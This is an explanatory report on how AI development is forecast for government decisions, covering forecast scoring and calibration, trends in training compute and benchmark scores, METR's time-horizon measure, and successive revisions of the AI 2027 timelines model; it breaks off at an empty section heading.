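# Forecasting AI development for government decisions: what forecasts can and cannot tell policymakers

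## Forecasts, probabilities and how they are scored

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating, usually in numbers, how artificial intelligence will develop and what effects it will have. A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity, usually a probability or a range with a date attached. Much of the method comes from meteorology, where forecasters have long had to publish a chance of rain and then see whether it rained. Psychologists applied the method to politics and economics, and research groups, companies and public bodies now apply it to AI. Governments are interested because they often have to write rules, spend money or prepare for emergencies before the technology exists.

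### What people forecast about AI

Some forecasts cover the inputs to AI development: chips, electricity, investment and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Others cover capabilities, measured by scores on standard tests (benchmarks) or by time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. Other forecasters estimate how many people will use AI, how much its makers will earn, or how it will affect safety, jobs and economic growth. Many also try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. People in the field call such a date a timeline.

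The survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covered several of these classes. Its 421 respondents forecast scores on five benchmarks, the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its models, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

Getting from one class to another takes a further forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it reaches widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, though that lag is a poor guide to AI because software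 spreads much faster than wiring. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Inputs are the easiest class to count, which makes them attractive to lawmakers. Sarma and colleagues note that they are also crude, since the same compute can yield different capabilities and developers can tune a training run to stay under a legal threshold. Counting inputs also requires precise definitions. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that anyone writing a question about FLOP per dollar has to specify whether the arithmetic is 8-bit or 64-bit and whether a multiply-and-add counts as one operation or two. They also have to specify how to count dollars, since a start-up can raise $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pay it back to them for chips and data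 centres.

AGI is even harder to define. One of Sempere's colleagues knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI". In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the full automation of labour the same chance only by 2116. Ministers who are given one of these dates need to know which question the researchers were answering.

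### Who makes the forecasts, and for which decisions

Research groups such as Epoch AI and METR collect measurements and extend trends. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, while platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold pool estimates from anyone who joins. Heads of AI companies also offer dates, but they have a stake in how people receive them. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test current models, which gives forecasters evidence to use. Governments have also paid for research on forecasting. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which the researchers labelled the top 2% of participants "superforecasters". The superforecasters' record comes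 mostly from short-range political and economic questions.

Different decisions call for different kinds of forecast. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to capabilities, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people have access to it, whereas labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects. They report that in war games in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with the definition of AGI and how much lead time participants thought they had.

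Forecasters have not always met these needs. Sempere complains that the opening questions of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress were about things like the number of language-processing papers due by 2030, which don't bear on any particular decision. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute similarly said at a June 2026 panel that researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Those questions are often about what would happen if the government acted, so they call for conditional or causal forecasts rather than unconditional ones.

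### From a vague phrase to a question with an answer

At the same panel, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters since the 1980s, objected to phrases like "a distinct possibility". Readers can take it to mean anything from 20% to 80%, so an expert who uses it instead of a number can never be shown to be wrong.

A point forecast gives one value or date. A probability distribution spreads 100% across all the possible answers, so it also shows how unsure the forecaster is. Around the end of October 2025, the estimate for Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. In late 2026, the headline estimate was 15 April 2030. An official who saw only the two dates would know that the estimate had moved about three years earlier, but not that the new date was well inside the range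 the crowd already considered plausible.

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules that settle whether the event happened. Mellers and colleagues, for example, asked forecasters whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or a confidence vote, or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. The Metaculus criteria for general AI, as reproduced on Manifold, require among other things that one unified system reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, by text, image and audio. Sarma and colleagues consider these criteria less demanding than many definitions of AGI, which would tend to make the forecast date earlier.

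The answer to a forecasting question can depend on the criteria its author chooses. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, and software checked every step. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute will not pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. A question about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem would therefore already be settled if it required a computer-verified proof, but would still be open if it required the prize to be awarded.

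Sometimes a question's resolution criteria become unusable. One question in the survey that Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category during 2025, so nobody could resolve the question. Judges also make mistakes and subjective decisions, so a forecaster's record depends a little on who does the judging. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, mention repeated wrong or disputed rulings on the betting platform Polymarket, and error rates of 1–5% where software resolved the questions. The scorer in AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* described some of the judgements on which milestones AI had met as "somewhat subjective".

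### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20% of the events they give a 20% probability happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Forecasters also call this resolution, which is unrelated to resolution criteria. A forecaster can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

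Paleka and colleagues illustrate the first case with a papal conclave. One forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming Pope. One of the 100 is elected, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five given 10% is elected, so this forecast looks less well calibrated, although a single election is too little evidence to establish that. Anyone preparing for the next Pope would still prefer the second forecast. Similarly, an official may have money to guard against only three of twenty possible AI threats. Giving each threat a 10% chance may be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the official choose which three.

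*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives real data for the reverse case. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecaster could clearly tell wetter days from drier ones but gave the wrong probabilities. Brier's remedy was for the forecaster to adjust the scale, and a user can do much the same by reading "90%" as "50%". No such adjustment can fix the flat forecast, because it contains no information about which event is likelier.

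### The Brier score

Brier also proposed what is now called the Brier score. In its usual modern form, it is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% probability scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on that question, and one who gave it 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

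| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double these values. Mellers and colleagues use that version, in which a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Anyone comparing published scores should first check which scale they use.

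Squaring the error gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who rounds everything to 0 or 100% without the skill to justify it "is fooling nobody but himself", as Brier put it. The score also rewards discrimination. In the conclave example, the flat forecast averages 0.0099, while the front-runner forecast does better at about 0.0085.

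Honest forecasting cannot remove the second part of the formula, *q*(1 − *q*), which makes scores on different sets of questions hard to compare. It reaches 0.25 for a coin toss and is close to zero for a very rare event. Meteorologists on the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research recommend looking at skill, which is accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast. Their example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is excellent but has little value. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, makes the same point with politics. Whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month is an easier question than whether Vladimir Putin will be president at the end of 2030.

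Average scores can mislead governments because they can rank a forecaster who foresees rare events below one who doesn't, even though an emergency planner would prefer the first. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses scores about 0.125. Another, who has no insight into the rare events but is moderately good on the coin tosses, gets a better score of about 0.1 (lower is better).

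### Why one surprise settles little

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a comment by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that forecasters still put the proof at 2035 a week before it happened. The early proof doesn't by itself show that they were wrong. If 2035 was their median, they had put half the probability on earlier dates, and even events with a 3% chance happen about three times in a hundred. A single outcome can refute only a probability of 0 or 100%, but it can be evidence for one group's forecasts over another's. If one group had given a proof in 2026 a 2% chance and another 20%, the proof would favour the second group ten to one. That would be a good reason to give the second group more weight, but it wouldn't show that 2% was a mistake given what people knew at the time.

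Testing whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate takes many questions. If events given a 20% chance actually happen 30% of the time, 20 such questions would be expected to produce six events instead of four, a difference that often arises by chance. With 400 independent questions, the expected number would be about 120 instead of 80, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. Metaculus simulated the effect of chance on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which its crowd had scored 0.207. A perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time.

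Scoring works worst for rare disasters. Sempere considers a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. Forecasters who say "about 0%" will probably have the better record for decades, until a catastrophe happens. Even then, the Brier scores barely differ. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, a steady forecast of 2% averages 0.0196 and a steady forecast of 0% averages 0.0200. Yet the difference between the two forecasts matters enormously to anyone deciding whether to keep a stockpile.

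### Questions that share one cause

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI mostly are not. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with an election. A forecaster in 2024 faces dozens of questions about American policy in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidency. An honest forecaster averages over both outcomes. A forecaster who instead assumes one winner and answers every question accordingly has about an even chance of appearing highly skilled. Among many contestants, the top scorer is therefore likely to be someone overconfident who got lucky.

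Many AI forecasts depend on the same overall pace of progress. If models improve faster than expected, coding scores, mathematics scores, time horizons and probably revenue will all be higher than forecast. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Some of this correlation is an artefact, because the comparisons use few models, and those models differ so much in age that almost any test would rank them in the same order. The figures also describe how models rank, not how forecasters' errors are related. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds that a single dimension of general capability dominates the data, and it would be surprising if forecasters' errors on such tests were unrelated.

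By a standard formula, if every pair among *n* questions has correlation *r*, the questions together carry about as much information on a forecaster's average error as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions would. With 64 questions, a correlation of only 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about nine independent questions, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves about two. Metaculus assumed in its simulation that the questions were independent, so luck probably played a larger role in that score than the figure of a quarter of the time suggests.

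Adding more questions of the same kind does little to test a forecaster's skill if one event can decide them all. Someone who did well on five AI benchmarks in one fast year may have made only one good guess, about the speed of progress. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods and varying both the forecast date and the outcome date. So far there have been few such periods for AI and none for AGI itself.

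## Projecting trends in computing power and AI capability

Few AI forecasts have been scored for accuracy, so most people who forecast AI start with a measured trend and extend it. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing what to measure and which years to fit is harder, and judging how long the trend will last is hardest.

### The growth of training compute

Training compute has grown exponentially, meaning it has multiplied by about the same factor each year. If a training run today uses *C* FLOP and the yearly factor is *g*, a run *t* years from now will use *C* × *g*ᵗ. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the factor for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has been about 5 since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown roughly 10,000-fold over the whole period.

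Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly growth factor. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though developers often keep the figure secret and larger runs may exist. Three more years of growth would bring that to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the low end of the interval and 11 × 10²⁸ at the high end. The projected date for reaching a given level varies less than the projected level for a given date. A hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years at the slow rate and 2.6 at the fast one, so a lawmaker who asks when models will pass a compute threshold gets a fairly stable answer, as long as the trend holds.

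Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of a little over 5-fold a year, which matches the measured growth in compute.

### What could slow it down

Training costs cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $150 billion in four years. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI across the whole industry is already nearly $1 trillion a year.

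Chip production is also growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The largest developers can expand faster than chip production for a while by taking a bigger share of the chips, because others still hold most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the largest developers may hold so much of that compute that their growth will depend on total production.

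Developers have also lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and other trends continued, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

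Power and construction limit growth to an even slower pace. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean that the capacity of the largest site slightly more than doubles each year. To maintain the earlier pace of growth, developers would have to link several sites or devote more of each site to a single training run. Long construction times make near-term forecasts easier, because much of the capacity that will be running in 2028 is already visible in 2026.

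Data is the hardest limit to put a date on. The stock of human writing grows slowly, but developers now also train models on text that other models produce and on problems whose answers software can check, so knowing how much human writing is left no longer clearly shows when developers will run out of data.

Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030. Its figures seem to me to fit a gradual slowdown after about 2027 better than either a sudden halt or four more years of 5-fold annual growth.

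### Why test scores follow an S-curve

Compute is only an input, so a forecast of capability also needs a measure of what models can do. Test scores are the obvious measure, and plotted over time they look like a stretched S rather than a straight line. A weak model answers only the few easiest questions. Scores climb quickly once models improve enough to answer the bulk of the questions. Progress then slows because only the hardest questions are left, along with any that have a wrong answer key.

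One way to straighten the curve is to use odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 2% to 4% correct multiplies a model's odds by 2.04, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25. Measured this way, the two gains are about the same size, although one is two percentage points and the other is ten. A two-point gain in the middle of the curve is much smaller, since going from 50% to 52% multiplies the odds by only 1.08.

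Suppose a model's odds of success on a test multiply by 4.5 every year, starting from a score of 2%. After one year it scores about 8%. A straight line through those two points predicts 21% after three years, but the model will score about 65%. A straight line through the steep middle part of the curve overestimates later scores and soon passes 100%. An official who hears that the best model scores 4% on a test of dangerous skills, up from 2%, should therefore not conclude that the danger is decades away.

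Straightening the line doesn't produce a natural unit of ability either, because equal steps in odds may not be equally hard to achieve or equally useful. Scores also depend on which questions are included. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that some benchmark makers filtered out questions that the best models of the day could answer, which makes models look weaker compared with people than they are.

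Tests also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so near the top that the test no longer distinguishes between them. They also report evidence of contamination across widely used tests. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Keeping questions secret and replacing them monthly helps, but replacing them makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

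Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. The index can remain useful after any one test stops being so, but a minister can't tell from a 14-point gain what AI can do.

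### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in time, a unit everyone understands, and its graph has become one of the best known in AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the graph with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously.

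Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people a second or so and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task was to identify which of four files was a shell script. A nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, but had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

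AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked the results. For each agent the researchers fitted a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The 50% time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers then plotted each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

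A 50% success rate is too low for most purposes. The horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter, though they doubled about as fast. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, the same formula puts the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week would then have a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. The 99% figure is extrapolated from the curve. Nobody has measured it, and METR says it would need many more short tasks to do so.

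A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that models struggle with some simple spatial problems and quickly finish other work that would take a person extremely long.

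### How fast the horizon is growing

If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. A 3-hour horizon that doubles every four months will double six times in 24 months and reach 192 hours, more than a month of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months instead, it will reach about 32 hours, less than a working week.

The doubling time estimated from METR's data varies widely with the start date of the fit. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set to 228 tasks and recalculated its estimates. The first two columns below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last applies each rate to the same 3-hour starting point.

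| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 40 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 143 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 880 hours |

A trend estimated over the long period uses more data and is less likely to be distorted by one unusually fast year. The argument for using the recent period is that reasoning models changed how developers build AI, and Epoch AI's index began rising faster at about the same time. So far, the recent trend has predicted progress better. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, the long-period doubling time of seven months implies a horizon of about 12 hours by November 2026, while the recent doubling time of four months implies about 49 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's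 GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

Those figures come from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The old task set no longer had enough difficult tasks. In May, METR had already marked horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but timing people on long tasks is expensive. In the January set, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

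Errors in the time horizons themselves affect a forecast less than one might think. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Systematic errors in those times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it shifts the date of any milestone by about five months. If the doubling time is wrong, the error in the forecast date grows with every doubling.

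The doubling time also has weaknesses. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 to 131 days when METR revised its estimates in January. The revision cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and to chance variation between runs. New testing software accounts for a smaller share, and the old and new trends also cover slightly different sets of models. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which would distort the trend.

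Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI directly from the results, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But models crossed this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years probably needed less improvement than the graph suggests.

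The data can't show when the growth will end. METR finds that an exponential fits its original data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't try to fit an S-curve because there has been no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Small changes in the data would therefore greatly change the estimated ceiling.

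### The gap between tests and real work

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking, which most jobs lack. The people it timed also lacked background knowledge of each task, like new hires or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues found that, on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI agents did about as well on these jobs as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

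"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also rated its longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. A forecaster can allow for a constant gap, since it only delays a milestone by a fixed number of doublings.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that there is a large and growing gap between the METR horizons expected from benchmark scores and those seen in AI companies' internal use. He converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into expected METR horizons and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon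 grew far more slowly than the extrapolated horizons.

The size of the gap is less of a problem than it looks. If the companies measure tasks by how long their own experienced staff would need, the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers could explain much of the gap. Even a constant 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. A widening gap would be much more serious, because the benchmark's doubling time would then not apply to real work. Four months at one company is weak evidence that the gap is widening, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which makes some of the strongest models. Still, he is measuring what governments care about, whereas software could mark even the messier tasks that Kwa and colleagues used.

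Judgement also lagged behind in other recent tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation sets for employees, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding answers that software can check, which works well for code and mathematics but badly for choosing a research direction. Forecasts for programming therefore deserve more confidence than forecasts for management or policy work.

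### From compute to a date

To turn a trend into a date for AGI, a forecaster also needs to know how far the trend must go. In a 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train AI capable of transforming the economy by comparing it with several biological "anchors". One was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. Another was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which were based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

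Cotra then projected chip prices, budgets and improvements in algorithms to estimate when somebody could afford the training. Forecasters combine these into "effective compute", which treats halving the number of operations needed as equivalent to doubling compute. If the requirement is *R*, the amount available now is *A* and the yearly growth factor is *G*, the wait is log(*R*/*A*) / log *G* years. Her median estimate was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

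The result of this calculation depends mostly on the requirement, *R*. At 5-fold growth a year, every factor of ten in *R* adds 1.4 years, and moving from the smallest anchor to the largest adds about 24. Nobody can check which anchor is right before AGI exists. The method did make people state their assumptions, and it showed that even a requirement that sounds absurdly large can be only decades away when the input grows exponentially.

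Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop: AI gradually takes over research tasks, which speeds up progress in chips and software, which lets AI take over more tasks. Davidson used the model to estimate the length of takeoff, the period between AI that could do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy and AI that could do all of it. His median estimate was about three years.

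Projections of what happens when AI systems do AI research depend heavily on a parameter often written *r*, the number of times that software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If *r* is above 1, the AI systems can keep speeding up progress even with a fixed supply of chips. The acceleration fades if *r* is below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than the systems improve. The other important assumption is how much a few tasks that AI can't do, or experiments that need scarce chips, slow the rest of the research. Economists and AI researchers disagree about both, and small differences can determine whether a model produces explosive progress or a modest boost.

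### The AI 2027 model and its revisions

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of the models behind it estimated what time horizon, on METR's measure, an AI would need to replace the best programmers at an AI company, and calculated when the trend would reach that level. The model also allowed for AI speeding up research, and for horizons growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the one before.

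The last assumption strongly affects the forecast. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total. A 3-hour horizon would reach about 1,250 hours after two years, instead of the 192 it would reach if every doubling took four months, and more than 11 million after three. At 40 months it would be infinite, even if it had started at 3 seconds. A critic who writes as titotal made this objection in June 2025, arguing that the starting horizon barely affected the forecast and that the data gave little support to the curve.

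One argument for the assumption is that someone who can carry out a one-year project probably doesn't need many new skills for a two-year one. Kwa and colleagues also accept that an AGI could have an infinite horizon. But this argument is about the future, and the measured trend doesn't show whether it is right.

The following table shows how the results of a simplified model of this kind change with its assumptions. The model starts from a 3-hour horizon at 50% success that doubles every five months, and it requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. It leaves out any speed-up from AI research.

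| Assumption changed | Months until the milestone |
|---|---|
| None | 47 |
| Starting horizon 2.3 times higher or lower | 41 or 53 |
| Doubling time of 4 or 7 months | 38 or 66 |
| Required horizon of 167 or 6,000 hours | 29 or 55 |
| 80% success, with a starting horizon five times shorter | 59 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 31 |

The starting horizon and the doubling time come from measurements, but the required horizon and the shape of the curve are largely judgements. Different choices for these two can move the forecast date by years.

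The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times in both directions. By the end of 2025 it had a new model, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the median to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR's January revision showed a faster trend. He had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the new rate, the shorter horizon brings the forecast forward by about six months. The faster doubling time takes six weeks off each doubling, which adds up to more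 than a year over the ten doublings that remain.

By August the team was looking for ways to rely less on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed strongly about faster-than-exponential growth. They preferred to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the team estimated how quickly that gain doubles. Uplift is closer to what they want to forecast, but estimates of it depend partly on programmers' reports of their own productivity.

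In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would give up its entire human research staff to have. The 2027 date is close to that of the original AI 2027 scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found measured progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%.

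Most of the methods in the November forecast give 2027. Extending the recent growth in models' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending programmers' reported uplift gives mid-2028. Davidson's newer toy model also gives 2027, provided that software can improve explosively without more chips. Several of these methods draw on the same few months at the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

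The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the team's full model. They ran it many times with different parameters and kept only the runs that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is sound. But when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model becomes more doubtful, and the remaining runs come from the part of it that nobody had much reason to trust. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They have looked for what went wrong with the original forecast but have not reached a firm conclusion.

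Outsiders can't easily check the observation that caused the revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If the true figure were near 1.3-fold, much of the case for revising the forecast would probably disappear.

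## Collecting judgements from experts, forecasters and AI systems

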